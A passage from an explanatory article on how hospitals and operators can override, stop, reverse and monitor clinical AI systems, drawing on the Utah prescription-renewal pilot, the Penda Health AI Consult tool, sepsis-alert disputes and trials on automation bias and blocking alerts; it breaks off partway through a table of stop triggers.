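# Overriding, Stopping and Monitoring AI Systems That Make Decisions About Patients

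## What it means to stop, reverse and monitor a clinical AI system

Clinical AI systems are programs that take in data about a patient and return a finding, a warning, a recommendation or an action. Some mark a suspected brain bleed on a scan for a radiologist to review. Others renew prescriptions or set insulin doses, in some cases before any clinician has seen the decision. Whoever deploys such a system, even one that renews routine prescriptions, needs ways to refuse a single decision, halt the system, undo what it has already done and notice when it is going wrong. These four tasks have different deadlines and often fall to different people, though they are often grouped together as "human oversight".

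### One renewal, from the request to the tablet

A woman in Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. Her prescription has run out, and she asks an AI system to renew it. This example follows the steps in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the contract for a state pilot of the company Doctronic's renewal system. Lisinopril is on the contract's list of permitted drugs, so the system may renew it for 30, 60 or 90 days. The contract doesn't allow the system to start a new drug or change a dose.

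The system first collects its input data. The woman proves her identity through an outside verification company and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the name, drug and dose from the photo. If the name does not match hers, the request ends. The system then checks Surescripts, a US network for exchanging prescription data, in case a doctor has since changed the prescription. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician. She then answers questions about whether the drug is working, what side effects she has, what else she takes, her allergies, any recent illness, and whether she has had the blood tests the drug requires.

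No step in this sequence opens her usual doctor's record, and the same office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the pilot should depend on access to it. Mistakes in the input are hard to catch later. For example, lisinopril can harm a fetus. If the woman has become pregnant and no question reveals it, the label will still match, as will the Surescripts entry, and the renewal will look appropriate to anyone who later works from the same information.

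Next the system either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. For the first patients in the pilot, a physician must also approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Every request still needed a practitioner's authorisation about three months after launch, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. This is *pre-issuance review*, in which a clinician must approve each decision before anyone carries it out. An *override* is a person's refusal or change of one decision or recommendation from the system, such as when a physician declines to approve a renewal or shortens the supply from 90 days to 30. The patient has a similar power because she can ask for a physician at any point.

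Once the prescription reaches the pharmacy, the decision has taken effect. The pharmacist sees that it came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician if something looks wrong, so one more override is possible. But a physician who notices a mistake at this stage has to cancel the order, or phone the woman and tell her not to take the tablets. This is a *reversal*, which means undoing or correcting a decision that has already taken effect. The patient is the last person who can step in, and she may be the only one who knows that she is pregnant.

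Suppose instead that a software update has broken the pregnancy question for every patient. Refusing one woman's renewal would not protect the others. The operator needs a *system stop*, which halts the system for all patients or for a defined group (here, perhaps, women under 55). It also needs a *fallback mode*, the predefined safe state or manual procedure that takes over when the system stops. For renewals, this could be a queue of requests for physicians to work through, but someone has to set it up beforehand so that requests aren't lost and patients don't run out of tablets. Finally, the operator needs a *look-back*, which is a search for every patient affected by a fault discovered later, followed by reassessment and notification.

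The EU's AI Act has separate clauses for overriding a single decision and stopping the whole system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in a particular case. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state", using a stop button or something similar.

A system can also get worse without anyone breaking it, through *drift*, which is a change in performance over time as patients, practice, data or the software change. Drift can't be detected from a single prescription renewal, which is one reason somebody has to keep checking the system's performance after prescriptions are renewed.

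### Four degrees of authority

What an override has to accomplish depends on what happens if nobody does anything.

At the lowest degree, the system only advises. For example, a tool that looks for brain bleeds on CT scans gives its finding to a radiologist, who reads the images alongside it and writes the report. If the radiologist disagrees, the finding goes no further. This override is easy, but it may leave no record unless someone has arranged to keep one. Without one, a hospital can find it very hard to work out how often its radiologists dismissed correct findings.

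A system at the next degree checks a decision that a clinician has already made. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes such a tool, AI Consult, at the Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. The clinician types a diagnosis or a drug, and when the cursor leaves the field, a language model reviews the notes up to that point. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the clinician can choose to open. A red result opens a window that the clinician must read and acknowledge before going on. This is a *blocking alert*, a warning that prevents an action until someone meets a condition, also known in clinical software as a hard stop. Here the clinician only has to acknowledge the warning, and can override it by keeping the original plan. This is somewhat awkward, because the clinician whose judgement is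 being questioned also decides whether the warning was right.

The Utah renewal under pre-issuance review belongs to a further degree, where the system decides subject to a physician's approval. If the physician does nothing, no prescription goes out. To override the system, the physician withholds approval or changes the order before approving it. However, a physician who has approved two hundred good renewals in a row may not read the next one closely. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to its rejection, can turn the approval into a formality. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses this problem in its January 2026 guidance on decision-support software. According to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, the agency considers the danger of over-reliance greatest when time is short.

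Systems that check clinicians tend to have the opposite problem, *alert fatigue*, in which clinicians get into the habit of dismissing warnings because most are false or unimportant. Penda encountered this during testing, when acknowledging one red alert could trigger another review, and so another red alert, before the clinician had finished typing.

Finally, a system can act alone. A closed-loop insulin pump reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose without anyone's approval. If the wearer does nothing, the decision takes effect, so to override it the wearer has to suspend the next dose before the pump delivers it. After that, the wearer can no longer override the dose, and only a reversal can help.

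Official schemes do not match these four degrees exactly. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, which classifies medical AI for the codes that US doctors use to report their services, divides "autonomous" software into three levels. At Level I, the software makes a recommendation that a physician must implement or reject, so a product can be labeled "autonomous" even though a physician makes every decision. At Level II, the software announces what it is about to do and must leave a reasonable opportunity to prevent it. The action needs no approval and goes ahead even if nobody reads the message, so for the purpose of designing overrides, a Level II system acts alone. At Level III, the software starts treatment and continues until a physician intervenes. The appendix has no separate class for software that checks a clinician's decision.

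The risk depends on what a system is used for as well as how much authority it has. A system that renews antihistamines by itself may be less worrying than one that only advises on chemotherapy. The law firm Katten reports that an FDA discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, proposes to base the agency's expectations on both clinical significance and autonomy.

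### The reversal window

The *reversal window* is the period after a decision when someone can still undo it before it harms the patient. Its length varies widely between kinds of decision.

Rapid-acting insulin starts to lower blood sugar within minutes. Nobody can remove the dose, but sugar or a glucagon injection can counter it if someone acts quickly. Clinicians usually have hours or days to cancel a prescription, because a pharmacist has to fill it and the patient has to collect it before taking the first tablet. If both the software and the radiologist miss a cancer on a scan, there may be months to correct the error, depending on how fast the tumour grows.

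A missed cancer leaves a long window for correction, but that doesn't make it the easiest of these errors to correct, because the window helps only if a second look is already scheduled. A patient whose blood sugar is falling often feels shaky and sweats, and a sensor can sound an alarm. A patient whose scan is reported as clear goes home, and no one has any reason to look at the images again.

A check prevents harm to the patient in question only if the time needed to detect the error, plus the time needed to act on it, is shorter than the reversal window. Suppose a faulty renewal goes out on Monday morning and the patient will take her first tablet on Wednesday evening. A physician who notices the error on Tuesday afternoon can prevent the harm by reaching the pharmacy within the hour. But if the physician leaves a message that nobody plays until Thursday, the patient will take the tablet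 even though the physician found the error more than a day earlier.

*Real-time monitoring* means checking a decision before it takes effect or within its reversal window. *Retrospective monitoring* means checking decisions, singly or in aggregate, after they have taken effect. When the check happens matters more than how it is done. A physician who reviews yesterday's renewals is monitoring in real time if the tablets are still at the pharmacy, but retrospectively if the harm is already done. Many cases fall in between. For example, if the woman on lisinopril is two weeks into a 90-day supply, a phone call can still spare her 76 days of a drug she should not be taking.

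In practice, a treatment decision can become hard to reverse before the patient takes any medicine. Penda first considered running its check when the clinician sent the patient on to the pharmacy or the laboratory, before any medicine had been taken. But Korom and colleagues report that by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take it back. Penda therefore made the check run earlier, each time the clinician leaves a field. It also chose a fast model over slower reasoning models that might have handled hard cases better, because late advice was of little use.

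Even a check that arrives in time may not change what happens to patients. Across 39,849 visits, independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had AI Consult. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A later randomised trial in 16 Kenyan facilities, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days. It also found better decisions but no significant change in short-term outcomes, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). These results are a good reason not to report the number of errors caught as a measure of patients saved.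 They are weak evidence against checking, however, because many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, and some errors take far longer than two weeks to cause harm.

### This patient and the next ones

A check that comes too late for one patient can still protect others. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes most monitoring of radiology AI as retrospective, with staff reviewing small samples of hand-labelled scans. If next month's sample shows that the software missed a bleed today, that won't help today's patient. But if the sample shows that the software keeps missing small bleeds near the skull, the hospital can warn its radiologists or stop using the tool for those cases.

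Protecting the current patient requires someone who sees the decision in time and has the power to change it, while protecting later patients requires someone who sees enough decisions to recognise a pattern and has the power to change the system. An organisation can do one well and the other badly. If a clinic's physicians correct every bad renewal before it goes out, they protect their current patients, but if nobody records the corrections, they will be making the same ones next year. A look-back can serve both purposes, because some of the patients it identifies may still be within their own reversal windows.

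Reviewers often summarize their findings as an *agreement rate*, the share of the system's decisions that a reviewing clinician judges appropriate. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended and with 69% of its decisions to pass a case to a physician. The physicians judged the recommended renewals on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI's questions failed to reveal a pregnancy, the physician would not know about it, and the renewal would probably count as an agreement.

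### Protocol, and the case for departing from it

Staff need a *protocol*, a written rule set in advance for when to follow, question or refuse the system's output. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, recommends that hospitals teach clinicians when to rely on a tool, when to question it and how to intervene. It compares clinicians to pilots in the 1970s and 1980s, who went from operating planes to supervising autopilots. Pilots began to miss warnings, trust the automation too much and lose manual skills, until the aviation industry changed its designs and training.

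A protocol for renewing blood pressure prescriptions might require the physician to approve the system's recommendation if the patient has had a potassium test in the past year, and to check first if the patient has not. A *departure* is either ignoring a recommendation that the protocol requires the physician to follow, or following one that it requires the physician to refuse or check first.

Either can be the right thing to do. Suppose the test is recent and the system recommends renewal, but the physician knows from a phone call that morning that the patient has been fainting. Approving the renewal would follow the protocol, but it would be wrong. Or suppose the test is thirteen months old, the patient has one tablet left and the nearest laboratory is closed until Monday. A physician might reasonably renew for 30 days and order the test, because a gap in treatment could be the greater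 danger. The people who wrote the protocol could not foresee every patient, and staff who never break a rule may simply have stopped thinking about it. Departures can still be harmful. A physician who skips the potassium check out of haste has also departed from protocol, and to an outside observer this can look identical to a justified departure.

Departures from the protocol are easy to confuse with overrides. A physician who refuses a renewal because the protocol tells her to is overriding the AI system but still following the protocol. If she approves a renewal without the check that the protocol requires, she departs from the protocol without overriding the system, and a hospital that logs only overrides will have no record of it.

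## Letting a clinician or patient refuse a single decision

Anyone who sets up an override has to decide who may refuse, whether a second person must agree, how many steps a refusal takes, whether it needs a reason, and what happens to the patient afterwards. A hospital policy that clinicians have the final say settles only the first of these. A case from Nevada shows how little effect such a policy can have at the bedside.

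### The sepsis alert at St. Rose Dominican Hospital

Adam Hart, a nurse, was helping in the emergency department at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson when an ambulance crew brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. As Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports, the charge nurse, who coordinates the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to follow the hospital's protocol by taking her to a room, measuring her vital signs and starting intravenous fluids. But Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing. He warned that her body could not clear a large volume of fluid, which might then fill her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered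 dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is Hart's own account, and the hospital declined to discuss the case. Nobody has published an exact date. Hart placed the event "a few years" earlier, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) uses the article's publication date instead. It's also hard to say how much the AI contributed, because a charge nurse who suspected sepsis without it might have insisted on the same protocol.

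An earlier Associated Press report, in Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), gives a different ending, in which the patient received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician intervened. Ordering dopamine would have meant rejecting the recommended treatment, while ordering a slow infusion would have changed only its rate. A screen that offers only "accept" and "decline" can't record the second decision, so it also needs a "change" option.

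By refusing, Hart avoided starting the fluids himself and delayed the infusion. But the charge nurse's instruction still stood, and the charge nurse could have asked another nurse to carry it out. Hart could not order dopamine, because nurses in his position carry out such orders but do not write them. His refusal also did not oblige a physician to come. The physician who came knew about the dispute only from being within earshot, and until then a woman with dangerously low blood pressure was waiting while two nurses argued.

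Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have enough control to take it. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. Hart understood the problem but had only some of the control needed to act on it. The hospital told Scientific American that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement, but a hospital could sincerely hold that principle and still have arguments like this one in its emergency department.

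### Who may refuse

Nurses are the obvious people to give this power to because they are usually the first to see the patient. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the information the clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. But nurses can be wrong too, and a delay in treating real sepsis can kill. One way to address both concerns is to let nurses pause a decision but not replace it. Any nurse could pause the fluids, which would automatically summon a physician, who would have to decide within a few minutes.

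Staff also have to know that they can refuse. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at UC Davis Health in California, said she had to act on a sepsis alert without knowing the reason for it. "I just have to do it," she said, as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. The patient's test came back negative. UC Davis replied that its protocols, such as taking blood after a sepsis alert, are recommended but not required, and that a nurse who strongly disagrees should use her judgement and contact the physician.

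She may not be alone. In a winter 2024 survey of 2,300 nurses, described in National Nurses United's *Risky Business*, 29% said that they could not override the AI software when they disagreed with it. The union surveyed its own members and campaigns for a right to override AI decisions within a nurse's scope of practice, so this is a poor estimate for American nurses in general. The answer is also ambiguous, because a nurse may give it when the software has no override button or when a manager objects to using the button. The first problem requires new software, while a different manager, or at least a clear rule, could fix the second. A hospital can find out which problem it has by asking its nurses whether they can override the software and comparing their answers with its written policy.

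Physicians have the most complete power to refuse a recommendation because they can order something else in its place. Giving this power only to physicians is a problem because they are often away from the patient. Pharmacists are good at catching dangerous drug combinations because they see the patient's other medicines and did not write the prescription, but they rarely examine patients.

Patients may not know that there is anything to refuse. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) argues that software performs a medical act when it analyses a patient's data and produces a clinical result, so the patient should be able to know about it, refuse it or ask for a human review, as with any other medical act. The paper describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software reads chest X-rays in places that have no trained human reader. Patients there do not learn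 that an AI system read their X-ray, and they have no formal way to ask a clinician to check it before staff send them for more tests or discharge them. The paper describes a similar gap in eye and tuberculosis screening in Zambia. In Ghana, people use symptom-checking chatbots on their phones with no clinician involved, and may not be able to tell from the screen that an AI system is assessing them.

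Brown and Yamoah worked from published studies and policy documents, and they note that nobody has systematically studied how patients in the region experience these systems. Their argument is also hard to put into practice, because clinics use the X-ray software when they have no radiologist, so a patient who refuses it may be refusing the only reading available. For the right to refuse to be useful, the clinic would have to send the image to someone elsewhere who can read it and tell the patient when to expect an answer. This would cost money, but probably much less than having a radiologist read every image, because only some patients would ask for it.

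European law requires somebody to hold this power but lets the hospital choose who. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that hospitals must assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee high-risk systems. Dennstädt and colleagues expected the duty to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed it. Training is probably the easiest of these requirements for a hospital to document, but Hart's case suggests that authority and support deserve at least as much attention.

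### A second approval, and the number of steps

Overriding a recommendation usually stops something from happening, as when a nurse declines to give fluids, and the patient may miss a treatment as a result. Overriding a warning lets the clinician go ahead with a drug or dose that the software flagged, which may harm the patient.

Requiring a second person to approve an override makes sense when a wrong override would do more harm than waiting for that approval. A physician who wants to exceed the maximum dose of a chemotherapy drug can usually wait an hour for a pharmacist to agree. A nurse who wants to stop an insulin infusion because the patient is sweating and confused should stop it first and explain afterwards. If every radiologist needed a colleague's agreement to dismiss a mark the software made on a scan, the software would create more work than it saved.

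The second person also needs information that the first decision was not based on. Hart got a second opinion from the charge nurse, but it was based on the alert and protocol he was questioning. A physician who examined the patient would have been better, partly because a physician could order another treatment. The rule should also name a substitute in case the second person does not answer, since the original recommendation stays in force if nobody answers the call.

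Each extra step makes a choice less likely, so the number of steps should reflect which mistake is worse. Suppose a physician can approve a prescription renewal with one click in five seconds, but needs ninety seconds to refuse one because she has to open a menu, type an explanation and enter a password. If she has doubts about 20 renewals in a day, she needs half an hour to refuse them all and less than two minutes to approve them. This will discourage refusals, even though nobody designed the system to do so. Refusing a recommendation should be about as quick as accepting it, but overriding a warning can reasonably take longer when the possible harm is worse.

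The extra work also takes time from other patients. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, estimated to Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente responded that it rigorously tests these tools and that decisions remain with care teams. Mitchell's complaint doesn't depend on the exact figure. If staff must investigate every alert before dismissing it, the hospital should count that time when it evaluates the system.

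Clinicians can judge an alert faster when it includes its reasons. UC Davis piloted a chest sensor called BioButton that flagged changes in vital signs without specifics, and Beebe says she often followed up on these alarms for nothing. The hospital decided not to adopt the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage over the existing monitors. Suchi Saria, who directs a machine learning and healthcare laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, argues that an alert should identify the signals that triggered it. This would help a nurse who is already suspicious, but it may do less for one who isn't. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, cites an experiment in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate and explanations did not fully correct the effect.

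### Dismissible warnings and blocking alerts

Unlike a blocking alert, a dismissible warning lets the clinician close it and carry on, even without reading it. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) explains that, because of alert fatigue, a blocking alert may prevent more harm than a dismissible one, but it can also delay or prevent treatment that the patient needs. Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues had tested this in a randomised trial at two hospitals affiliated with the University of Pennsylvania and published the results in 2010.

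The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the main hospital already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some kept doing it. From August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to either the usual phone calls or a new alert in the ordering software.

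The alert was nearly a complete block. Its message was that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A clinician ordering the antibiotic who thought the need was urgent could phone the pharmacy. The alert window also had one coded exception, for using the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used it for only seven alerts, so it did not become an easy way around the block.

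The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the blocking group, 57% of the 194 alerts succeeded. In the comparison group, the software silently recorded 148 occasions when it would have shown the alert, and clinicians did not reorder within ten minutes after 13.5% of them. Strom and Schinnar also report that the blocking group was 88% less likely to reorder. That figure appears to be a reduction in the odds, because the blocking group's reorder rate was about half the comparison group's (43% against 86.5%). The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, but the two groups still differed when the trial ended.

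The ethics board was at first so confident in the alert that it questioned whether withholding it from the comparison group was ethical. It let the researchers proceed with monthly monitoring for unintended effects, which found four patients in the blocking group whose treatment was delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The researchers found no infection or clot in the four patients' records that the delays could have caused. According to Penn Medicine, the board still considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial after six months instead of the planned seven.

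The alerts in the blocking group involved 52 patients, and the delays affected four of them, or about one in thirteen. These delays do not show that the alert did more harm than good. Nobody reviewed the records of the patients who went on to receive both drugs, so the number who bled is unknown. The board had no way to identify the patients whom the alert had protected, only those whom it had harmed or might have harmed.

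The wording of the alert may have contributed to the delays. A clinician who urgently wanted the antibiotic was told to phone the pharmacy, but one who wanted to start warfarin was told only to discontinue the antibiotic. The alert gave no instruction for a patient who needed both, and two of the four delays involved warfarin. Strom and Schinnar do not make this connection, and two cases are far too few to prove it. But it would be easy to check a new alert for the same gap by asking, for each drug or action it blocks, what a clinician should do if the patient needs it.

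The trial is almost twenty years old, and its alert followed a fixed rule. The two drugs were known to be dangerous together, so the software could be wrong only about whether a particular patient should have both. An AI system can also be wrong about the general claim behind its alert, which makes a block harder to justify. More recently, errors fell at the Penda clinics in Nairobi even though clinicians could keep their original plan after a serious warning. The two studies measured different things, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of alert is better, but the Penda results suggest that a warning can change decisions even when clinicians can override it.

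A blocking alert is therefore easiest to defend when the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse, the software is rarely wrong, and someone can lift the block at any hour. A dismissible warning suits most other cases. If half of a system's alerts are false, as Mitchell estimated for his hospital, blocking alerts would delay proper care about as often as they prevented a mistake. Any hospital that introduces a block should check every month for patients who went without treatment because of it, as the researchers did in Philadelphia.

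### Whether people notice the errors

The right to refuse protects patients only if someone notices that the system is wrong. Three recent experiments tested whether clinicians notice such errors by showing them recommendations that contained deliberate mistakes.

The first took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports its results. The researchers asked 44 physicians to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. Consulting them was optional, and about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians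 Wrong*.

The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If these scores average all six cases, the effect on the cases with flawed advice was probably bigger. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it would have averaged about 62% on the other three.

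However, the trial had no group without AI. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases and the other group on only three, so some of the gap may come from losing helpful advice rather than from being misled by bad advice, and the experiment can't separate the two. It also doesn't show why physicians accepted the errors, though *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, mentions overconfidence in technology and a diffusion of responsibility as possible reasons.

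The same problem doesn't affect a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, because both of its groups saw the same kind of planted errors. In this trial, 72 physicians with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light, which the researchers calculated from the output of three different language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be anywhere from slight to substantial. Because the physicians saw the benchmark statement and the case ratings together, we can't tell which one helped. On a ward, the benefit would depend heavily on how often the light turned red for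 good advice, because clinicians would soon learn to ignore frequent false warnings.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 cases each, with ten correct recommendations and eleven wrong ones. Participants could accept or reject each recommendation with equal effort. They gained ten points for a right choice, lost ten for a wrong one, and learned the correct answer after every case. These conditions for refusing are far better than most clinicians have, but participants still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They also rejected 16.5% of the correct ones.

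Participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but they often accepted the wrong ones anyway. The study has serious limits as a measure of clinical skill. Choudhury and colleagues recruited participants through a paid online panel and did not verify their credentials. GPT-4 drafted the cases, which a physician then checked, and nurses do not usually diagnose from written cases. The researchers also counted 50 missing answers as rejections, which probably made participants look slightly better at catching errors than they were.

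Experience helps clinicians resist wrong suggestions, but perhaps less than one would hope. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

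In all of these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. This could bias the results in either direction. Clinicians who rarely see an error may become less watchful, but they may also take more care with a real patient than with a written case. A hospital can investigate this by adding deliberately wrong recommendations to simulated training cases, as the review of sepsis care also suggests. It should not rely on its count of overrides, because a low count can mean either that the system is nearly always right or that nobody is checking.

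### Asking for a reason

Recording the reason for a refusal helps reviewers decide whether to change the software, the protocol or neither. But entering a reason takes a few seconds, and some clinicians may accept a doubtful recommendation to avoid doing it. It makes sense, then, not to require one for minor advice, such as a reminder to update a patient's address. For a treatment recommendation, the clinician can enter the reason after the refusal takes effect, so that the patient doesn't have to wait.

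Free-text answers are the most informative, but they're slow to write and read. A short list works better if each entry leads to a different action. Here is an example for refusing a sepsis alert that recommends fluids.

| Reason | Example | What a reviewer might do |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment would harm this patient | Kidney failure, heart failure | Add a check or an exception to the protocol |
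| The data are wrong or out of date | Faulty blood pressure reading, another patient's result | Trace the source of the data |
| Another diagnosis explains the signs | Bleeding, dehydration | See whether the system confuses the two conditions |
| Treatment has already started | The ambulance crew gave fluids | Stop the alert from appearing after treatment |
| The patient declines | The patient wants comfort care only | Make sure the system can see the patient's wishes |
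| We cannot do it now | No working intravenous line | Fix the supply or staffing problem |
| Other (please say briefly) | Anything else | Read every answer and look for missing entries |

Suppose staff refuse this alert 200 times in three months. As their reason, they choose "the treatment would harm this patient" 58 times, "another diagnosis" 46 times, "already started" 38 times, "data are wrong" 24 times, "patient declines" 14 times, "cannot do it now" 8 times and "other" 12 times. A reviewer opens the 58 records in the first group and finds that 35 of the patients were on dialysis. The hospital then has good grounds to change its protocol to require staff to check for dialysis before starting fluids. At ten minutes a record, the review takes less than ten hours.

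Suppose the same 200 refusals were recorded using a worse list of reasons: "clinical judgement", "not indicated", "disagree with alert", "will monitor" and "other". The first three mean almost the same thing, and none gives a cause. Staff choose "other" 131 times and "clinical judgement" 52 times, because these are always true. To be reasonably sure of finding the 35 dialysis patients, the reviewer would have to spend about thirty hours reading 183 records. More likely, the reviewer will report that most refusals were for "other" reasons, and the next dialysis patient will get the same alert.

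Removing "other" would make matters worse, because staff with an unlisted reason would have to choose a false one, and reviewers couldn't tell which reasons were false. It's better to write the list from real answers. A hospital could collect short free-text reasons for the first hundred refusals, group them, and turn the common ones into entries. After that, someone should read the "other" answers every month and add an entry for any explanation that keeps coming up.

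When entering a reason lets a blocked order go through, that reason needs more scrutiny, because a hurried clinician may pick whichever one gets the order accepted. Clinicians in Philadelphia seldom used the coded exception, but a hospital should still check a sample of these reasons against the patients' records.

Reasons for refusals also don't cover the mistakes found in the experiments, which happened when clinicians accepted bad advice. To help find these, the software could occasionally prompt someone who has just accepted a recommendation to say what they checked first. Doing this for one in fifty acceptances might be enough to show whether anyone is checking, without annoying people too much.

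### What happens to the patient next

A refusal leaves the patient without the recommended treatment, and possibly without any treatment. The four patients in the Philadelphia trial went without a drug after an alert blocked a dangerous combination. The alert's design did not ensure that anyone would find an alternative.

The simplest option is to take no further action after a refusal. This is fine for a reminder about a routine blood test, where the clinician can be trusted to remember or where forgetting does little harm. Another option is to return the patient to the previous treatment, which works when the physician rejects a dose change. For anything urgent, the refusal should pass the patient to a named person who has a deadline to respond. If Hart had been able to press "pause and call a physician", the software could have paged the emergency physician and, after five minutes without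 an answer, a second one. The review of sepsis care recommends a "diagnostic time-out" when AI output conflicts with the patient's physical state, and the page would be a way to make sure it happens.

The next shift also needs to know about the refusal. If Hart had gone home and the alert was still on the screen, a colleague could have started the fluids without knowing about the refusal. The record should display the refusal, the reason and the new plan wherever the original recommendation appears. The same alert should stay silent while the reason holds, so that staff don't have to dismiss it repeatedly, but it should return if something important changes. For example, a dialysis patient whose temperature rises to 40°C may well have sepsis, and the earlier refusal applied only to the fluids.

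## Stopping the whole system and falling back safely

Staff can refuse an AI system's recommendations one at a time only while they have time to judge each one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported too many alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a feature of Epic's electronic health record software that flags patients who may be developing sepsis. The hospital paused the model.

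Figures published the next year support the nurses. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts before and during the pandemic in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the three weeks after a hospital's first COVID-19 case, total daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of inpatients fell by 35%. That is about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient.

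Some of the extra alerts may have been right, because the remaining patients were sicker and COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, but a count of alerts can't show how many were. Nurses can run out of time even when many of the alerts are correct. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that staff can respond to only so many alerts, however much money and equipment their hospital has. Epic has since released later versions of the model, so these figures are weak evidence of how the current one behaves, and a hospital that uses it should count its own alerts.

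The hospital in Michigan had to decide whether to stop the system more than a year before anyone published those numbers. Other hospitals will probably also have to decide quickly, based on staff complaints and a partial count. The decision is much easier if someone has already settled who can stop the system and what happens to the patients once it stops.

### Planning the stop

Suppose a software update breaks the renewal service's pregnancy question. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the physician on call reads messages from two women on lisinopril who say they are pregnant. The software asked neither of them about pregnancy. The physician needs to know whether she may stop the system herself.

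Dennstädt and colleagues describe a hypothetical breast cancer system in which a named "AI Clinical Lead" can disable the recommendations at once, leaving clinicians with a plain display of the patient's data. Naming someone is a good start, but one person can't always be available. A service that runs all night needs a rota, or a rule that the physician on duty can stop the system without asking anyone. The rule is usually better, because a needless stop adds some hours of manual work, while a fault that nobody stops over a weekend keeps reaching new patients until Monday.

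The hospital should also check that it can stop the system without the vendor. Otherwise, a physician who wants to stop it has to ask the vendor to do so.

Staff are more likely to use this authority if they have a list of triggers, meaning events that justify a stop without further discussion. For the renewal service, the list might look like this.

| Trigger | What to stop | Fallback mode |
|---|---|---|
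| The pregnancy question is missing, or records the same answer for everyone | Renewals for women under 55 | Physicians handle these requests |
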